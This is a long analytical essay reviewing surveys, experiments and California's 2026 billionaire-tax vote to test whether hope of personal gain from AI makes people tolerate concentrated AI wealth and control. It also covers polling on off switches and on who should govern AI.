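Asking people what they expect avoids having to guess. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, asked a representative sample in Great Britain about the risks and opportunities of AI in their own work. Among workers, 10% expected to be winners and 24% expected to be losers. The answers partly matched the exposure scores, but also varied with education, gender, age and sector of employment.

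The expected winners and losers from AI differed on immigration and on investment in education and training, but showed similar support for redistribution. This similarity counts against the aspirational view, and against explanations based on self-interest more generally, because the losers should have wanted more redistribution even if hope had no effect on the winners.

"Similar" results could still include a modest difference, because so few people expected to win. In a survey of 2,000 workers, for example, about 200 would expect to win and 480 to lose, and the margin of error on the gap between the two groups would be about 8 percentage points. But the small number of expected winners also limits how much their hopes could affect a vote. If expecting to win made each of them 10 points less likely to support redistribution, overall support among workers would fall by only 1 point. If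 fear made each expected loser 10 points more likely to support it, overall support would rise by 2.4 points.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a November 2026 study supported by the AI developer Google DeepMind, has newer evidence about people who expect AI to take their jobs. It surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and sorted most of the workers by what they mainly value in their job. About 1,500 British workers also placed themselves on a five-point scale from left-wing and for redistribution to right-wing and for free markets. The middle column shows how much further they leaned towards redistribution, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation higher they rated the risk to their own job.

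| What the worker mainly values | Lean towards redistribution (UK) | Expect AI to be good for the number of jobs in their industry, among those who expect it to replace their own (four countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 0.02 | 23% |
| The work itself | 0.06 | 44% |
| Colleagues and community | 0.12 | 48% |
| Status | 0.14 | 54% |

Only the figure for people who value community is clearly larger than chance would explain, and the one for status is borderline. Chance could also explain the gaps between people who work for pay and each of the other groups. By comparison, people in high-income British households leaned 0.29 standard deviations further towards free markets than those in low-income households. Present income seems to matter more than fear of AI here.

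The last column shows how hard it is to tell who expects to lose from AI. Many people who thought AI would replace their job also thought it would be good for jobs in their industry, so they may have expected to find other work easily. When Jacobs looked instead at people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who worked mainly for pay or for the work itself favoured redistribution more. Jacobs stresses that these are only correlations, and people who already favour redistribution may be more pessimistic about AI.

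### Experiments that changed people's view of AI

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. All participants revised an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

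People who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs than people who didn't. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them or that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They were clearly more supportive of government training and slightly more supportive of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs, whereas the aspirational view implies that they should have wanted less help from the government. They also placed themselves further to the left.

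Haslberger and colleagues conclude that the participants expected to do well themselves but worried about other people. Political scientists call this concern for society "sociotropic". The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not registered it in advance. They had expected that using AI would frighten people into wanting more protection.

Some details also weaken the result. Men's support for training rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's did not change. Support for unemployment benefits rose among men and fell by about the same amount among women, so the small average increase partly reflects the larger number of men in the sample. Men and women moved left equally, but they described their politics just after answering the policy questions and may have wanted to sound consistent.

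The experiment is also a weak test of whether expecting to benefit from AI makes people less supportive of redistribution. Using ChatGPT made at most about 8% more people expect to benefit. If each of them had become 10 points less likely to support redistribution, average support would have fallen by less than 1 point, too little for the experiment to detect. The results show that any such effect was smaller than whatever made people more supportive.

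Dollman (2025), in *AI Dislocation and Economic Ideology*, tried to change people's hopes directly. In mid-2024, 178 people read that AI would reshape the distribution of income, then took a four-question quiz that supposedly predicted how they would fare. Dollman actually assigned the results at random, telling half that people like them would rise to the top of the income distribution and the other half that people like them would move down. Participants then answered questions about socialism, capitalism and hostility to the rich. One question asked whether they would rather take much more from the richest 1% and give the poor $100 million, or take less and give the poor $200 million.

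The predictions had no significant effect on any of the measures. The design is almost ideal for testing aspirational voting about AI, but with groups this small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.42 standard deviations. Many participants also didn't believe the quiz. Even among those who received good news, 23% reacted negatively, and some suspected the researchers had made it up. Others were retired and had no reason to care what AI would do to their careers.

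Seeing AI do one's own work is more convincing than a quiz. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and co-authors (2025) in which workers watched videos of language models performing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Warnings that powerful AI may arrive soon seem to have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang in which forecasts of an earlier arrival made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

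ChatGPT's release was also a natural experiment, because it threatened some careers more than others. Inglese used a British panel survey from 2017 to 2024 and estimated, from job advertisements and exposure scores, how much AI had damaged the prospects of people studying different subjects. Those in the harder-hit subjects became slightly more supportive of redistribution. The shift was between 0.004 and 0.026 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of exposure, depending on the method and exposure score, and only some of the estimates were statistically significant. This fits the aspirational view, because people who had expected to do well lost some of their prospects, but the small size of the shift suggests that few of them changed their minds.

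### Other people's losses

People can expect AI to help them and still expect it to hurt the country. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that a majority thought digital technology and automation were a major threat to overall employment and increased inequality, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. If people's views on redistribution depend on what they expect for the country, a confident software engineer may support redistribution as much as a worried clerk does.

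This would explain why winners and losers gave similar answers in Britain, and why using ChatGPT made people more positive about AI and more left-wing. It also fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that even a politician's optimistic statement about AI slightly raised support for redistributive measures. Lall's results fit less well, unless workers in exposed jobs are also more hopeful about the country or earn more.

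Optimism about AI may affect the kind of help people prefer more than whether they want help. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom AI helps and harms. A later version of the study found that people who saw AI as a threat wanted to tax and regulate it, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, that help might include retraining, education or financial assistance for people changing industries, all of which cost public money. Northeastern University reports that the same team also found that people across party lines preferred retraining to other responses to AI job losses.

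These questions were about AI's effects on workers and consumers in general, so they do not show whether someone who expects to gain personally would agree to pay for the retraining.

### A pay rise is different from a share of the profits

Lall's argument works best if AI's gains come as wages. In the five-person example from Meltzer and Richard's model, suppose AI raises one person's income from 27 to 33 and leaves the other incomes unchanged. The mean rises from 30 to 31.2. A 50% tax, which used to bring this person 1.5, would now cost them 0.9, so they have a reason to oppose it.

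Suppose the richest person owns the AI company and their income rises from 64 to 133 at the same time. The mean becomes 45, and the person earning 33 would gain 6 from the tax. This worker has gained from AI, as they expected, and has four times as much reason to support redistribution as before.

Many people seem to expect something like the second outcome. In a June 2026 survey of American workers, 51% said widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, and 6% said it would mostly benefit workers, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026). In Britain, about two-thirds of the public thought the gains would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. So even people who expect a pay rise may want to tax the owners.

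General questions about redistribution can't separate views on taxing high pay from views on taxing owners, but Bottan and Preuss ask about taxes on capital separately in their registered trial.

### Most of the evidence predates the job fears of 2026

AI has become much better at the office work that exposed workers do since these studies were done. When Haslberger and colleagues ran their experiment, 23% of participants never used the ChatGPT accounts they had. The survey by Borwein and colleagues seems to date from November 2023, according to what looks like a copy of the team's magazine article posted by Vandenbroeck. Dollman's experiment and the data Inglese used end in 2024, and Green and colleagues published in the first half of 2025. Lall's findings were already in the first version of the paper, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which came out in August 2025.

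Workers appear to have become less hopeful about AI. In a June 2026 survey, two-thirds of American workers expected AI to make working life worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). In a survey conducted from April 16 to 29 and reported in King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), half of the British public thought that unemployment caused by AI could be worse than a normal recession. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans saw about the same risk of losing their own jobs to AI until the end of 2025, but *The Politics of AI* found a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026.

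Common Dreams reports that graduates, who hold most of the jobs exposed to AI, were still more likely than other American workers to think AI could improve their work. Lall's argument implies that if they lose that confidence, exposure will begin to raise their support for redistribution. It already seems to have done so, very slightly, among the British students.

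## How far do people accept concentrated AI wealth and control?

People may have little tolerance for concentrated wealth from AI, contrary to what the aspirational explanation assumes. In 2026 most people in Britain and the United States doubted that AI's gains would be widely shared, and most Americans did not trust AI companies to decide how the technology develops. But many Americans had no settled view on who should decide instead.

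Several of the polls come from organisations with a stake in the results, including an AI company, so it matters who ran or paid for each one.

### Who people expect to gain

In April 2026 the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people in the United Kingdom for the Policy Institute at King's College London and asked which of three statements about AI's economic benefits came closest to their view. Opinium also asked 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with more than ten employees.

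| "The benefits will ..." | Public | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mainly go to wealthy investors and large companies" | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| "be shared fairly across society" | 7% | 18% | 18% |
| "mainly go to workers whose productivity improves" | 6% | 14% | 17% |
| Don't know | 22% | 11% | 7% |

Employers are better placed than most people to profit from AI, and they were far more excited about it than their workers were. Most employers still expected investors and large companies to get the gains.

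Americans are similarly doubtful. In a poll for *The Economist* on May 9–11, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 64% thought it slightly or very unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, while 28% thought it somewhat likely and 8% very likely. Two months earlier, for *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 Americans how much they trusted leaders who say that AI's productivity will benefit everyone. It found that 36% had at least some trust in the claim and 56% distrusted it. Both polls suggest that about one American in three believes AI will benefit everyone, as some of the best-known people in the industry say it will.

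Not many people expect AI to help them personally, either:

- In the British survey, 27% agreed that "AI will improve my life" and 38% disagreed.
- In a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults on March 19–23, 34% thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives and 55% thought the reverse, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year earlier, the figures were 38% and 44%.
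- In a survey of American workers by the polling company Ipsos and Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, one-third expected AI to improve their jobs. Semafor reports that the share was four in ten among those earning $100,000 or more and 19% among those earning less than $50,000.

These figures limit how much tolerance personal hope could explain, especially since the most hopeful people tend to be well paid already.

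### Whether people accept what they expect

Someone who expects investors to get most of the money may think investors deserve it, or that nothing can be done. To find out whether people object, pollsters have to ask what should happen.

Blue Rose Research ran two large online surveys. The firm also tests which messages raise support for the Democratic Party, so it has a reason to look for economic grievances. In December 2025 it asked 6,265 Americans to choose between two descriptions of the country. One began "Things in America are rigged for the elite" and added that only big corporations and the wealthy can get ahead. The other described the country as mostly fair and ended "If you work hard and play by the rules, you can get ahead." Respondents chose the first by 64% to 26%. People who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 chose the second by 47% to 41%.

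The second description is close to the belief that supports aspirational voting, and only a quarter of Americans chose it. That seems to conflict with the roughly 70% who told pollsters before the pandemic that people could still move up through hard work. Americans may have become more pessimistic since then, but the question format also matters, because Blue Rose Research made respondents pick one description when many people believe both that effort pays and that the rich play by their own rules.

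In March 2026 the firm asked 6,594 people about AI directly. Fifty-five percent said tech companies "should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI" and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, while 24% said companies should profit as much as the free market allows. Trump voters also preferred the first statement, by 46% to 30%.

Another question asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or giving companies incentives to outcompete the rest of the world. Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* took this as a sign that the case for trickle-down economics has "largely fallen apart". The result doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the wording favored the first option. That option promised new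 jobs and health care, while the second described companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US".

These polls show that most people don't approve of unlimited AI fortunes, but they don't show that people care much about them. In early 2026 Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

### Human control and concentrated control

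Questions about who controls AI can easily mislead, because human control and concentrated control differ. Humans control AI if they can correct it or switch it off, and that control is concentrated if only a few of them can do so. If one founder held the only off switch, AI would be under human control, but almost nobody would have a say in how it was used.

Support for human control is overwhelming. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the group's own online survey of 1,007 likely US voters on June 10–11. It asked whether they agreed with three statements:

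- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch (86% agreed and 6% disagreed).
- The risk of losing control of AI is serious, and Congress should ensure that it is addressed (84% and 7%).
- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it (82% and 8%).

People tend to agree with statements interviewers put to them, especially when nobody mentions a downside, so the true figures may be somewhat lower. But the AP-NORC poll of October 2026 found that a similarly large majority favored keeping AI under human control.

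None of this shows whether people object to a few companies or officials being in charge. The statement about the off switch did not specify who would control it. The AI Policy Institute lists several ways to shut a system down, such as restricting access to specialised chips, revoking customers' access to a model, or cutting the power to a data centre. Each requires a company or official with the authority to act.

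Strict human control of AI may therefore require fairly concentrated control. If anyone could run a powerful model on their own computers, power over AI would be widely spread, but nobody could guarantee that every copy would shut down. A voter who wants a guaranteed off switch may accept a small group controlling it. So these large majorities are not evidence against tolerance of concentrated control, and might even contribute to it.

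### Which people should decide

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), of the research organisation RAND, asked about this more directly in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 American adults from RAND's own survey panel whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" AI systems as these become more capable. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above".

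"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership, while private firms and the US government each had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a lack of opinion, but some respondents may have chosen it because they distrust everyone on the list. Either way, choosing it does not mean accepting the present situation, in which private firms run the most capable systems. Of the same respondents, 78% rated the importance of oversight at 6 or more out of 10, and almost half gave it a 10.

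By far the largest survey comes from one of those firms. Anthropic (2026) paid YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The survey found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution it covered. By comparison, 43% trusted independent experts, 20% trusted the federal government, 20% trusted international bodies, and 19% trusted state and local government.

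Reassuringly, the result is unflattering to Anthropic, which paid for the survey. But the survey also found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. That finding suits Anthropic better, because the company has published proposals for mandatory safety tests and for government power to block dangerous models.

Other pollsters have made people choose between AI companies and an alternative. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports the survey firm's poll of 1,690 adults on June 18–29, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports the group's own poll from spring 2026. Fathom favours giving independent experts a role in overseeing AI.

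| Choice | Poll | For the alternative | For companies | Net support for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | AI Policy Institute | 62% | 24% | +38 |
| US government or AI companies have the final say in safety disputes | Verasight | 49% | 15% | +34 |
| Shared decision-making or leaving it to companies | Fathom | 53% | 35% | +18 |
| US government or Anthropic trusted more to judge whether a model is safe | Verasight | 30% | 14% | +16 |
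| Public AI infrastructure or private companies | Fathom | 50% | 37% | +13 |

Companies get less support than the alternative in every comparison, but the margin varies widely. It is largest on safety rules, where companies would be judging themselves, and smaller on who should build the infrastructure. More than a third of Americans would leave AI infrastructure to private companies, which is more than the 15% in Anthropic's survey would suggest. Opposition to company ownership also seems weak, since only 36% called it "very important" for the government to build public AI infrastructure, compared with 90% who said the same about protecting children.

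Fathom also found that 61% of Americans trusted tech companies on AI, ahead of federal agencies at 51% and elected officials at 37%. The figure for companies is far above Anthropic's 15%, but the two surveys asked different questions. Fathom asked whom people trust to lead the transition to AI, and may have counted mild trust. Anthropic asked about making the decisions, and counted people who didn't know or skipped the question as not trusting. Semafor reports that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup. Trust in AI companies depends so much on the question that no single figure deserves much weight. The rank of companies relative to government also varies, but independent experts came first in both the Fathom and Anthropic surveys.

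A panel of independent experts would still be a small group that most people cannot remove, and giving the US government the final say would also concentrate control in the hands of officials. People seem to object less to control by a few than to control by those who profit from it. In Verasight's poll, only 9% thought AI companies proposed regulations out of a genuine wish to protect the public, while 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities in the network's May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults also saw a desire for more power as one reason companies promote AI.

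The preference for government over companies does not come from admiration for whoever is in office. Although a Republican was president, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the US government to have the final say in safety disputes. In the CBS poll, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately.

The preference also has limits. In another poll for *The Economist* in March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans supported than opposed limits on the US military's use of AI tools, and that many thought AI companies should be able to set such limits. People who distrust AI companies may still want them to resist the government when the government seems dangerous.

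Most of the evidence on control is American. King's College London found that 52% of people in Britain agreed that AI would lead to "less transparency and accountability in corporate decision-making", while 22% disagreed. Even among employers, 60% agreed. When Ipsos put the same statement to Americans in January 2026, 36% agreed and 50% disagreed. American polls may therefore be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, though a statement about how companies make decisions does not measure who people think should control AI.

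### When rivalry with China comes up

Americans become more tolerant of concentrated control when a question mentions national leadership. Fathom found that 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understand the risks better. But when asked to choose between international coordination and the United States keeping full control of its own course, only 49% chose coordination, while 41% chose national control. Republicans preferred national control.

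In the RAND survey, people who were more worried about China leading in AI were more likely to want the US government or private American firms in charge. By the study's estimates, someone whose worry was five points higher on the ten-point scale had about twice the odds of choosing the US government rather than "none of the above", and about 1.7 times the odds of choosing private firms. Worry about China was not clearly linked to support for partnerships. People who thought it important for the United States to lead were more likely to choose every arrangement, including a multinational partnership. Fear of a rival seems to draw people to concentrated control more than a desire to lead does.

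In June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12% thought their own country was, according to the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on its survey of 3,488 adults. A politician or company could therefore appeal to this fear by arguing that breaking up or restraining American AI firms would help a country that many Americans already think is ahead.

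Such an argument would not depend on anyone hoping to get rich. The Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30. If this view came from hope of personal gain, it would probably be more common among young people, who have most of their careers ahead of them.

It is less clear that rivalry makes people accept great fortunes. When Blue Rose Research asked what the government's priority should be, only 20% chose the option that mentioned outcompeting the rest of the world. That option also mentioned lost American jobs, which may have lowered its support. A fairer test would leave out job losses and ask whether people would let AI founders keep their wealth if taxing it slowed the country down.

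### Do people who expect to gain accept concentrated control?

Someone who expects AI to improve their life might be content to leave its developers alone, though the hope of getting rich is hardly a reason to want a few companies in charge. None of these polls reports how the same people answered questions about both their own gains and concentrated control.

The Quinnipiac poll comes closest to answering this question. It asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. 5% said they do, 47% said they do not, and 46% didn't know enough to say.

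| Household income | Expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives | Say AI's leaders represent their interests | Say AI's leaders do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26% | 5% | 45% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 38% | 6% | 53% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 37% | 3% | 52% |
| Over $200,000 | 52% | 8% | 48% |

The richest group was twice as likely as the poorest to expect AI to do them more good than harm, but hardly more likely to feel represented by AI's leaders. Comparing income groups may not show how individuals' answers are related, but the overall totals limit how many people could have given both answers. Even if everyone who felt represented also expected AI to do them more good than harm, about 85% of the 34% who expected this would not have felt represented. They might still accept those leaders' power, but the Quinnipiac University Poll did not ask about that.

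Heavy users of AI are more likely to benefit from it, but they support government involvement about as much as other people do. About 6% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than other people did, and were much less inclined to slow or stop AI development. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved, slightly more than the 71% of all respondents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result from a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Among heavy users, 29% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 9% of non-users. But 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of non-users.

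Fathom found more of a difference, describing "super-users" as consistently the most willing to trade governance for speed. They were also younger, more often male and slightly more Republican than others, any of which could explain their answers. In the RAND study, for example, men's odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" were about two and a half times women's, after adjusting for age, income and views on China. After similar adjustments, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were no more likely than the poorest to choose private firms. They were more likely to choose partnerships, which would give companies only part of the control.

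The only experimental evidence is indirect. British adults whom Haslberger and colleagues encouraged to use ChatGPT became more hopeful about AI and less supportive of government limits on it, as one would expect if hope made people more tolerant of the industry's power. But they also came to see AI as less of a threat to humanity, which would itself be a reason to want fewer limits. The study also did not measure views on who should control AI.

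## Does support for taxing great fortunes survive a campaign?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI companies should not be free to make unlimited profits, but they say so before anyone has spent money to change their minds. A harder test came on November 3, 2026, when Californians voted on a 5% tax on the wealth of every billionaire in the state. The campaign broke the state's spending record for a tax measure (CBS News, 2026). Voters rejected the tax, but on the same day they made a tax on high incomes permanent.

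### What Californians voted on

According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, California has a few hundred billionaires, many of whom made their money as executives or investors in technology companies. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth in 2027. It covered any billionaire who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, so that they could not avoid the tax by moving away later. The California Budget & Policy Center thought opponents would probably challenge that rule in court.

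The union SEIU United Healthcare Workers West sponsored the measure and expected it to raise $100 billion. Ninety percent would have gone to health care, mostly to offset federal cuts, and the rest to education and food assistance.

Business interests responded with Propositions 41 and 42. The official voter guide from the California Secretary of State explains that if either received more "yes" votes than Proposition 40, the courts could stop the tax even if a majority had voted for it. Proposition 3, which another union-backed campaign put on the ballot, concerned a tax on high incomes that voters had passed in 2012 and extended in 2016. It would otherwise have expired in 2030, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026) gives the results for all five tax measures:

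| Proposition | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Make a tax on individual incomes above $371,000 permanent | Passed |
| 40 | Tax billionaires' wealth once, at 5% | Failed |
| 41 | Set transparency rules for taxes, which could also have blocked Proposition 40 | Failed |
| 42 | Ban wealth taxes and retroactive taxes | Passed with 51.3% |
| 43 | Make it harder for local governments to raise taxes | Failed |

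Proposition 40 was losing by 52.8% to 47.2% when the Associated Press called the result on November 9 (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). California counts postal ballots for weeks, and on November 20 the share against was 52% (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026).

Proposition 42 may matter for longer, because state legislators cannot override it and only another popular vote can make a wealth tax possible again. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes it as a new obstacle to future attempts. The union says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find the money for health care.

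### How the lead disappeared

The tax led in public polls for most of the year. The table shows the polls that reported both support and opposition, with net support in the last column.

| When | Poll | Yes | No | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | UC Berkeley and Politico | 50% | 28% | +22 |
| March | Berkeley IGS | 52% | 33% | +19 |
| August | Berkeley IGS | 48% | 41% | +7 |
| Late September | NBC and Telemundo stations | 48% | 38% | +10 |
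| October | PPIC | 46% | 52% | −6 |
| November | The vote | 48% | 52% | −4 |

The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) asked likely voters about the state's proposed billionaire tax several times, which makes its figures easier to compare. Support fell from 54% in May (PPIC, 2026) to 52% in September and 46% in October (Madden, 2026; CPA Practice Advisor, 2026; NBC Palm Springs, 2026; Political Wire, 2026; Bramwell, 2026).

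Support fell less than these headlines suggest. Between the Berkeley IGS poll in March and the vote, it dropped only 4 points, while opposition rose 19. On balance, most of the new opposition came from people who had been undecided. The comparison is inexact because the poll covered 5,019 registered voters, and many registered voters do not vote in midterm elections. Still, nearly half of those who voted supported the tax after months of advertising against it.

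In a private poll by David Binder Research, support fell from 55% to 41% after respondents heard arguments from both sides, while opposition rose to 53%. A different poll, funded by opponents, put support below 50%. The "yes" campaign replied that its side had still led after respondents heard the arguments, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Poll Funded by Opponents of California’s Wealth Tax* (2026). Such results depend heavily on which arguments the pollster chooses, and voters in a real campaign hear arguments many times, from people they may or may not trust.

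### Who fought the tax, and what they spent

Opponents of Proposition 40 spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters. One opposition committee, Building a Better California, raised over $333 million, nearly a third of it from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt also gave a large amount. The committee also campaigned for the measures designed to cancel the tax, so some of its money went to that rather than to arguing against Proposition 40 itself.

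Spending these sums made sense for the people facing the tax. If 200 billionaires had shared a $100 billion tax equally, each would have owed $500 million. The whole opposition campaign cost less than 0.4% of what the tax was supposed to raise.

Brin and Google's other founder, Larry Page, began cutting their ties with California before the vote. Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years and made a deal with his company, Meta, that would help him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. If such deals became common, even a large tax on founders' wealth could leave them in control of their companies.

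The tax had opponents besides a group of rich men. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, fought it and endorsed Proposition 42. Planned Parenthood, the California Medical Association and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax. The California Democratic Party, the California Labor Federation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, supported the tax.

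### A tax on billionaires lost and a tax on high incomes won

The aspirational explanation predicts the opposite pair of results. If voters were protecting the money they hope to earn, the income tax should have been harder to pass, because a young doctor, lawyer or programmer can reasonably hope to earn more than $371,000, even though such incomes are rare. Only about one Californian in 100,000 is a billionaire (a few hundred among some 39 million people).

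Voters in other states have also chosen to tax incomes that people have some chance of reaching. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates on higher incomes, including 8.4% on income over $1 million. Mark Baldassare, who directs PPIC's surveys, says that Californians tend to think "somebody else will be paying taxes, not me". That is close to what Meltzer and Richard's model predicts for most voters, and it leaves out the possibility that they might one day pay those taxes themselves.

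But the two California measures are hard to compare. Proposition 3 kept a tax that had been in place since 2012, while Proposition 40 would have created a kind of tax that no state had tried. Christopher (2026), in *5 tax measures are on the California ballot*, found that the state's voters tend to reject new taxes, and Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, places Proposition 40's defeat in a long record of such votes. Proposition 3 also had more support before most of the advertising began, with 62% in early polling against 54% for the billionaire tax.

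The AP Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted, gives some detail about who opposed the tax:

- Most voters under 30 said they voted yes, while roughly seven in ten of those aged 65 and over voted no.
- About half of voters with household incomes under $100,000 supported it. Among those with higher incomes, close to six in ten opposed it.

The age pattern doesn't fit hope of becoming rich, which alone should have made the young the tax's strongest opponents. The income gap fits self-interest a little better, although almost nobody in either group would have owed the tax. Party may explain much of both patterns. LAist reports that in the March poll 72% of Democrats favoured the tax and 72% of Republicans opposed it, and the published figures by age and income do not adjust for party.

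Self-interest is a more plausible reason for passing Proposition 42. Its supporters said it would protect retirement savings and pensions, while the union's side replied that the billionaire tax had never applied to ordinary retirement accounts. Someone with $80,000 in a pension fund who believed the supporters had a good reason to vote for the ban. The lottery winners in Sweden and Ethiopia likewise turned against taxes on what they now owned.

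### Why people voted no

The published AP figures show who voted which way but not why. Evidence about voters' reasons comes mainly from experts' interpretations and from earlier polls that asked people what worried them or which arguments convinced them.

In the UC Berkeley and Politico poll in March, 64% of respondents worried that the tax would drive businesses out of California, 59% that the state would lose future revenue and 54% that billionaires would leave, according to Awesome Capital (2026). The same share, 64%, worried that taxes on the middle class would rise later. Yet half of respondents said they would vote for the tax, so at least 14% supported it while worrying that businesses would leave, because 64% and 50% add up to 114%.

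*Will California Take a Bite Out of Its Billionaires?* recounts that in the spring, a poll question that described the measure and told voters the highest taxpayers might leave still found 52% support. The fear of departures may have become more persuasive once well-known billionaires started to leave. The state relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, and the Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* cites an estimate that departures would cost it a net $25 billion in the long run. A voter who believed that estimate could vote no while still wanting billionaires to have less.

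Robert Swonger, an auto glass technician near Sacramento, seems to have been such a voter. He told the Associated Press, "I would like billionaires not to have as much money as they do," but did not believe that taxing them "out of existence" would work. But he is one voter whom a reporter chose to quote, so his views may not be typical.

Doubts about the design were common too. Critics of the measure publicised a January poll in which 44% said that giving 90% of the money to health care was too much, and 31% thought the split was right. The poll memo, *A new survey finds voters skeptical*, reports that 35% found the argument that only about 200 billionaires would pay very convincing, compared with 38% for the claim that businesses would leave and 37% for the claim that billionaires could avoid the tax by spending seven months a year elsewhere. These gaps are small, so the memo is stronger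 evidence that both sides had usable arguments than that one side's were better.

The tax also lost some allies because its revenue was earmarked for health. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, calls the earmark "an unforced error". Schools and other services would have received little of the new money, but they could have lost funding if billionaires left and stopped paying income tax. A teachers' union could therefore oppose the measure without sympathizing with billionaires.

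That opposition may have swayed voters, since those who know little about a tax often follow politicians and groups they trust. Democrats heard opposite advice from their party and their governor. A 2022 vote looks similar. Newsom campaigned against a tax on incomes above $2 million to pay for electric cars, and it lost 58% to 42% even though the ride-hailing company Lyft had paid for most of the "yes" campaign (Fortune, 2022). But Newsom also called the measure a giveaway to ride-hailing companies, so voters may have disliked its sponsor rather than followed his advice.

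Advertising is the hardest influence to measure. By August 2, committees formed for this measure had raised $31.4 million in favour and $11.3 million against (California Secretary of State, 2026). Most of the opponents' money appears in later totals or went through broader committees. Support for the tax then fell 6 points in PPIC's polls over two months. This fits the view of Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, that the campaign against it "was a success".

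The timing does not prove it, because the advertisements, Newsom's opposition and the arguments about design reached voters in the same months, and their effects can't be separated. Competing measures added confusion. In September, likely voters supported the tax and also supported both measures that could cancel it, according to LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026).

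A better study would have interviewed the same voters in spring and again in November, asked how rich they expected to become, and recorded which advertisements they had seen. Without that data, hope of becoming rich remains a possible reason for some "no" votes. But it isn't needed to explain the result, and the other reasons have at least some evidence.

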